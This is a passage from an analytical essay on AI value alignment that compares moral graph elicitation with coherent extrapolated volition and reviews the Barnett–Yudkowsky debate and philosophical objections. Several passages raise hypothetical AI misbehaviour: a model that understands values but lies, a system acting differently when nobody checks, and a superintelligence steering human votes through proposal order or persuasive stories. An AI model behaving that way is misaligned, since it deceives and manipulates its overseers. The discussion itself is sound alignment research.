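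The choice of model is more contentious. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots, in which a small group of paid contractors compares replies under instructions from an even smaller group of employees, is neither very legitimate nor easy to audit. OpenAI trained GPT-4 this way, so the interviewer's output on what matters may reflect those contractors' judgements as well as human writing in general. The trial was also entirely American, and the researchers say they don't know how well the method would work in Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. That depends partly on whether people there share the model's priors.

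### Moral judgements before chatbot training

One way to separate the contractors' influence from the text's is to study base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) asked whether such models already contain moral judgements that researchers can extract without human labels. They tested four open-weight models on questions such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice.

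The method starts with random labels for a few claims, then repeatedly proposes labels for others. It favours sets of labels in which the model can predict each label from the rest, and penalises contradictions. On about 2,000 items from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, the resulting labels matched people's judgements at least 81% of the time for all four models. The base version of the smaller Llama model did barely better than chance when asked directly.

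The method also did well on parts of ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios. For Mistral, one of the smaller models, accuracy on commonsense morality rose from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian comparisons, where the model picks the more pleasant of two situations, accuracy rose only from 49% to 60%. Much of the moral judgement therefore seems to come from the original text, though some kinds are much easier to extract than others.

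These results support the idea that models carry shared priors, but the benchmarks favour cases where people agree. ETHICS used English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, and its designers discarded ambiguous items. In moral graph elicitation, participants answer questions about abortion, where agreement is especially hard to find. The benchmarks also test a different skill, since a model can correctly classify feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat as wrong without being able to infer whether the student would rather be studying.

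The method has its own version of the sign problem. If the labels contain no contradictions, swapping every "true" and "false" won't introduce any. The score can only favour the ordinary labels over their opposites through its other part, which measures how predictable the labels are to a model that has learned how people use "true" and "false".

Alizadeh and colleagues also measured bias, using statements that various groups of people have various human rights. Base models failed on 11.97% of the statements and chatbots on 9.85%, while the extracted labels failed on 4.1%. The method helped least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. All the models did better when a statement said that people "should have" a right than when it said that they "have" it. Prejudice may not fully explain this gap, because "women have the right to equal pay" is false as a description of the law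 in some countries. But the gap shows that a small change of wording can change a model's answer to a moral question, which is a reason to test several versions of the interviewer's prompts.

### The dispute over whether values are hard to specify

Before language models could discuss ethics, many alignment researchers worried that nobody could describe human values precisely enough for a machine. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that its program might poorly match its designers' intentions. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with someone who wants their mother out of a burning building and wishes for her to be further from its centre. The wish doesn't specify that she should be alive and unhurt.

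In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguished an AI that understands human values, but might lie or stay silent, from a function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is. GPT-4 gives generally sensible answers to moral questions, and Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor about almost any outcome. He thought this put GPT-4 on a path towards a solution about as good as human judgement. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

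Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. The complexity of wishes mattered to him because a complicated goal is harder to get into an AI's preferences than a simple one, even if the AI understands it perfectly. Barnett answered that he had explicitly declined to attribute to MIRI the view that a superintelligence would struggle to make such predictions.

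Another commenter suggested a way to reconcile the two positions. Human values are complicated, so a designer is unlikely to hit them by chance, but a language model lets the designer refer to them with a very short instruction to call GPT and ask it what's good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate account of his side. A critic replied that "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answers is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem. Others pointed out that a stranger would be slow, lack context, and be less intelligent than the system asking for advice, whereas a language model could be part of that system.

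The defenders are right that a built-in model could give much better advice than a stranger, which answers the doubt about quality. But the system also has to act on the advice, and calling either one doesn't ensure that it will.

Barnett's evidence weakens the older worry that designers would have no usable record of human judgement before someone built a superintelligence. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach GPT-4's command of language so early. Designers now have such a record, though an imperfect one, and moral graph elicitation depends on it.

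Ambitious value learning needs more than this, because strong optimisation favours outcomes that the model overrates. Suppose a model's score for an outcome is the outcome's real value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width centred on zero. A system that picks the highest-scoring outcome from a large set should expect about half of that score to be error. If the model occasionally makes enormous errors, nearly all of the score could be error. A model that agrees with people about ordinary outcomes may therefore misjudge the extraordinary ones that a powerful optimiser would find. Barnett considers it unreasonable to require better than human judgement, and argues that MIRI's older essays didn't require it. The point about the essays is fair, but it doesn't make a human-level judge safe to optimise against.

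### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Some commenters thought that current models already act on human values to some extent. Vojta Kovarik wrote that these models do care about people's preferences and their own guardrails, but that it remains an open question whether powerful systems would do so robustly. Such a system would have to avoid acquiring competing aims, correctly apply what it had learned to new situations, and keep doing so under much more optimisation pressure. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models resist attempts to talk them out of their restrictions without separate filters on inputs and outputs.

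Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them. The 2018 result implies that GPT-4's answers alone can't settle this. A model could call curiosity wiser than discipline because it wants children to flourish, or because it wants the approval of whoever is asking. Engineers can look inside a model more easily than inside a brain, but they still have to work out what its parts represent.

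An interviewer's motives matter less if participants can check its work. They can check the cards and stories it writes, but not the questions it leaves out. Motives matter much more in a system trained on the moral graph that acts on its own. GPT-4's skill at recognising and describing values is no evidence that such a system would act on them when nobody was checking.

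## What the method shares with coherent extrapolated volition

A moral graph records which changes in people's values others regard as learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed much earlier that an AI work out such changes itself. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. Klingefjord and colleagues call this perhaps the most popular account of what AI should optimise, and offer their method as an alternative. Both approaches are based on what a wiser person would endorse, but they differ mainly in who works that out and how far they take it.

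### From a decision to a volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his volition, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. An AI that serves volitions needs a procedure for inferring from facts about Fred what he would want, and Yudkowsky lists the conditions the procedure should meet.

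Knowing more is enough to resolve the diamond example. Thinking faster covers plans that Fred would improve if he had another week to think. Being more the person he wished he were is harder. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. An AI that looks inside Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred of Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. No such beings exist, but the AI predicts that Fred's wish to be free of hatred will grow even after he gives up the myth. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

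The extrapolated people also have to have grown up "farther together", because someone who developed alone in a padded cell would turn out differently. Under the last conditions, the AI should use only those of Fred's desires and traits that he would want it to use, and the procedure can rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

Each condition is a normative assumption in the sense of the 2018 result. No fact about Fred's brain gives his wish to be free of hatred more authority than the hatred. Yudkowsky assumes that the wish has more authority, and supports this mainly with cases where few people would disagree. He adds that any rival standard also comes from a human mind, so the procedure would take it into account.

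### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three quantities, which he calls ad hoc, to describe how a prediction about someone's wishes can go wrong. Spread is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree after hearing the explanation. At a medium distance, it would seem obvious to them only after long education and argument. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

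The AI acts for humanity only where people's volitions cohere. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there were an 80% chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the predictions become too chaotic, the AI must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

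Yudkowsky attached several warnings to the proposal, which describes a goal but gives no method for reaching it. He feared that people would enjoy arguing about what humanity's volition would be and neglect the technical work, so he barred members of a mailing list from speculating about it unless they donated to his institute, at $10 for 48 hours. Two days after writing the essay, he decided that his rules about agreement might make it too hard for humanity to replace the procedure with a better one, so he made them optional. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

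The most serious warning is that the procedure could work as designed and still produce a terrible outcome. If only 20% of people turned out to be kind when extrapolated, the other 80% might disenfranchise them, or allow anyone with a computer to create and torture innocent minds. Yudkowsky refused to prevent this with a list of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. As a safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

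### Whether it treats people as black boxes

Klingefjord and colleagues say that coherent extrapolated volition treats people "like black boxes", observing their behaviour and simulating what they might want. They liken it to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and object that such approaches train models on opaque reward functions, which may differ from people's real values in unforeseen ways. With a moral graph, engineers can audit the alignment target and trace unwanted behaviour to a particular context.

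The critics' description doesn't match the 2004 text on behaviour. Yudkowsky's AI might start from a "complete readout of your brain-state", and he wants it to approximate the ideal of a detailed model of each mind. In the case of Fred and Steve, the AI has to look inside Fred's mind, because his words and actions suggest a killing for the public good and only his thoughts reveal the hatred. This gets around Theorem 1, as reading Alice's program does in the poker example, but somebody still has to label the parts of the brain. Yudkowsky comes closer to the critics' description in one passage, where he speculates that very crude guesses about people, based on little information, might correctly predict some of what humanity wants.

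Critics fairly complain that coherent extrapolated volition is opaque, and Yudkowsky's essay contains support for this that they don't use. He thought an AI would hurt people by displaying its reasoning about their volition, because they would consult it when they ought to be inventing their own philosophies. He wanted it to "shut up and help". A moral graph is far more open, though a model trained on it is harder to audit than the graph itself.

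### Where the two procedures differ

| | Coherent extrapolated volition | Moral graph elicitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who does the idealising | An AI that predicts people's wiser selves | Participants, judging stories that GPT-4 wrote |
| How far it goes | As far as the AI can predict, with less weight on distant wishes | One step per arrow, though the ranking can chain several |
| What counts as convergence | Strong, clear agreement without strong opposition | A majority of yes votes on one move in one context |
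| What happens without it | The AI leaves options open or shuts down | The graph gives no recommendation, and a model uses its discretion |
| Whose views it starts from | Those of everyone alive | Those of whoever takes part, 500 Americans in the trial |
| Who can check the result | At most a Last Judge, with a single yes or no | Anyone, one card or arrow at a time |

The closest link between moral graph elicitation and coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's idea of distance, which is how hard it would be to explain to a person's present self what their extrapolated self wants. A transition story, which describes someone moving from one value to another, is practically a test of whether that change lies at a short distance. The trial asked people for their answers, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would predict them.

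Both procedures can also build a long extrapolation out of short ones. When a correspondent asked how the AI would pick out the wisest volition, Yudkowsky replied that it has to start from a person's present judgement of wisdom, then work out which standard that person would choose if they knew more, and then which standard the resulting person would choose, climbing "from the foothills of your current self". In a moral graph, the same participants judge the first arrow and the last, rather than progressively extrapolated versions of them.

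Votes don't record how strongly anyone feels. If 60% of voters mildly approve of a move, 10% strongly object and the rest are unsure, the move gets an arrow under majority rule, whereas Yudkowsky's original rules might have blocked it. The trial also lacked his caution about saying yes, since it required the same majority for modest and drastic moves.

The two methods also differ in what happens when people disagree. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI can shut down and do nothing further, but a chatbot that reaches a gap in the moral graph still has to reply, so it will use whatever values it picked up elsewhere.

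To decide whose views to start from, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, and asked what they would advise an atheist building the AI to do. They couldn't persuade him to consult only Muslims, so they would tell him to include the whole world. Yudkowsky would give them the same advice, so he follows it himself. He hoped that extrapolation would correct many of people's initial errors, but conceded that different starting procedures might settle on different end points, each best by its own standard. A moral graph doesn't extrapolate its participants, so it can't correct a narrow sample this way. It can add participants from elsewhere, which people already know how to do.

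### One believer, two procedures

In the trial, the "Religious Adherence" card left out its author's condition that it apply only to fellow Christians, and the card lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth". No step of the method required anyone to consider whether her religion is true.

Coherent extrapolated volition would start with that question. Nobody can run the procedure, so her case can only show what it would have to settle. She objected to encouraging other faiths because she believed they were false. Yudkowsky's AI would treat that belief like Fred's belief about the box. A better-informed version of her might drop the objection if she is mistaken, while a better-informed Buddhist might convert if she is right.

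The wish to be a better person also matters here, since the concern for others she described in her interview might outlast her faith, as Fred's hope outlasts his belief in celestial beings. She could reply that her faith isn't a guess about the contents of a box, and that she would never want a version of herself without it to speak for her. She would have some grounds for this reply, because the AI is supposed to use only the traits she would want it to use.

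The AI would then look for coherence between her wishes and everyone else's. She wanted a chatbot not to encourage Islam, and many Muslims would want the opposite. Yudkowsky expected hostile wishes to cancel out like this, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, would add up. What remained might resemble the card that beat hers. The two procedures could therefore reach similar answers, although moral graph elicitation would rely on voters finding a story convincing, and coherent extrapolated volition on an AI predicting how she and the rest of the world would change.

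Both moral graph elicitation and coherent extrapolated volition might overrule this participant. Among humans, Yudkowsky thinks a helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of running other people's lives. He thought a superintelligence called for different precautions. GPT-4 was not a superintelligence, and its guesses about the participant were unreliable, so by Yudkowsky's rule for humans it should have accepted her "No" when it interviewed her.

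### A graph that an AI extends

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligence could one day add values and arrows to a moral graph. People would check the additions themselves or rely on weaker AI systems that they can evaluate. The researchers call this "process-based moral supervision". Their evidence is that trial participants could assess claimed gains in wisdom, along with the ambiguous 89% endorsement figure.

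A good reason to want new values is that AI systems already face situations no human has faced. A single assistant can talk to hundreds of millions of people. If it recommends a quiet river road to every driver who would enjoy it, the road stops being quiet. The assistant might learn to consider what happens when everyone takes its advice, which a human adviser rarely needs to do. People could check this change without having been in the assistant's position, because the problem it addresses is an ordinary traffic jam.

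Other changes would be harder to check, and the proposal brings back open-ended extrapolation. The arrows show a direction but set no endpoint, so an AI could keep adding them for as long as people approved. Writing down each step addresses the complaint about opacity, but it doesn't guarantee that the steps lead to a good outcome.

A parent might attend to what excites her son. It may then seem wiser to attend to what will still interest him next year, then to the habits of mind that keep an interest alive, and then to changes to his brain that would keep him interested for life. Someone could present each value as a clarification of the one before, but few parents would accept moving directly from the first to the last. Errors also accumulate. If 5% of approved arrows are independent mistakes, a chain of 20 has only about a 36% chance of containing none. Later arrows might correct some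 mistakes, but only if people could still recognise them.

Checking only the steps of the chain can let a bad drift through. Asking people to compare the two ends is a safeguard, but it could preserve old prejudices and block real progress. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 inspecting the America of 2000. Most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. He expects that some features of any good future would horrify people today, and he asks whether people in the past should have a veto.

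In the historical case, the judges changed along with the values, because the people who considered the next question had grown up after abolition. An AI-extended graph could imitate this by having people live by a new value for some years before they vote on its successor. This would be close to the gradual growth Yudkowsky describes, but with real people in place of predicted ones. However, a superintelligence would have to wait years for each new value, which its owners might not tolerate.

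The 2024 paper's arguments conflict on whether people can judge values they have never lived by. It argues that values cards can be trusted because people learn a value's path of attention only by using it regularly. But it defends the graph partly on the grounds that participants can evaluate moral reasoning "without having lived through it themselves". Perhaps people can recognise wisdom that they couldn't put into words, though the trial doesn't establish this.

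As a first test, researchers could use the method's data to compare how participants who had considered an abortion and everyone else voted on the arrows for the abortion question. The result would be rough, because the 60 conversations that mentioned such experience would supply at most about 180 votes. If the groups disagreed even about an ordinary human situation, there would be little reason to trust people's verdicts on values that only a superintelligence had ever used.

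### Objections to an ideal judge

Philosophers have long disputed whether a person's good is what they would want if they were fully informed. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable because no single judge could properly appreciate every life the person might lead. If the judge lives them one after another, the earlier lives will affect how the judge experiences the later ones. Someone who has already been an atheist and a Buddhist, for example, can't experience Christianity the way someone who has known nothing else would. If the judge instead forgets each life before starting the next, the verdicts reached inside different lives may conflict, with no neutral standpoint from which to settle them. Sobel writes that the limitations that idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

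A year later, Connie Rosati asked whether people can evaluate their options from outside the lives those options offer. She also questioned what authority a fully informed self would have over the original self.

Coherent extrapolated volition can withstand these objections if its scope is very limited. Yudkowsky expected it to provide something like emergency first aid, based on wishes that nearly everyone shares. Fred can object to an AI that turns the solar system into paperclips without sampling every possible life. The objections become serious if the AI chooses between whole ways of life.

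A chain of small endorsed steps does not need an all-knowing judge, because a participant compares only two values in one context. A smaller version of Sobel's problem remains, because someone who has moved from discipline to curiosity remembers discipline as a person who has already changed, and GPT-4 always writes its stories from that person's point of view.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, also asks which way of idealising someone is right. Engineers could make a machine cleverer without changing its goal if the goal were written in a known place. People's values aren't written in such a place, so idealising people partly creates the values it is supposed to reveal. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for the sake of concepts the present Carlsmith can't grasp.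 The best explanation this "galaxy Joe" can give is that it's kind of like happiness. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, and he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has found something precious or become an alien.

Galaxy Joe's volition is what Yudkowsky would call a long distance away. Yudkowsky's original rules would give galaxy Joe little power to demand the patterns of light, but much more power to warn people against something they would regret. A moral graph avoids galaxy Joe altogether as long as voters have to understand each move from one value to another.

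Moral graph elicitation also avoids an endless regress. Carlsmith finds that whenever he designs an ideal process of reflection, he can think of another process to check it, and then another to check that one. In moral graph elicitation, the checking stops at a vote. The designers chose to stop there, and people who distrust majorities will want a reason for that choice.

The moral graph also has the problem of changes that justify themselves. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists who read it into egoists. A convert could sincerely report that the novel had clarified what really mattered and that he no longer needed to choose by altruism, which is almost word for word what the definition of "wiser" requires. Yudkowsky's procedure has the same problem because it relies on each improved self to approve the next, and a brainwashed person may approve of the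 brainwashing. The moral graph has some protection, since most voters haven't read the novel and can reject the convert's account. That protection would weaken if a superintelligence wrote the stories that people read just before they vote, because those stories could change voters' values as the novel changed the convert's.

### The order of the steps

Carlsmith also worries that the order in which someone learns things could determine their final values, even if they eventually learn all of those things. For example, someone who meets a lover of the Stoics at the right moment may come to live by Seneca's teachings and interpret everything they learn afterwards in light of them.

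What the student ends up valuing could also depend on what he learns first. He might move from easy evenings to absorbing ones or to evenings with friends. If he learns absorption first, he may come to find company a distraction, but if he learns friendship first, studying alone may strike him as bleak. He would endorse either path once he had taken it. A moral graph can partly avoid this problem by recording arrows from easy evenings to both alternatives, so that both remain visible.

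The order in which people participate still affects how the graph forms. The first participant to express a value can set its wording for everyone who matches it later. GPT-4 also generated stories during the trial, which gave early cards more time to collect votes.

With an AI-extended graph, order would matter much more, because the values people had already adopted would shape how they judged the next ones. Yudkowsky suggests a way to measure this kind of influence. He would let programmers who disliked the predicted outcome try a different starting point, up to three attempts in all. Choosing one of three outcomes is about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and he thought anyone who needed more was incompetent. A superintelligence that decided which branch to propose first at each of ten two-way forks could choose among as many as 1,024 outcomes, or 10 bits, and people would have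 approved every step.

One precaution would be to give several groups copies of the same graph, propose additions to each in a different order, and compare the cards they reach. If the groups arrived at similar values, order would matter less than Carlsmith fears. If they didn't, people would have to choose among the results for themselves. Carlsmith thinks they would have to do that anyway, since a hypothetical self's values can't settle what a person should value unless that person decides to defer to them.
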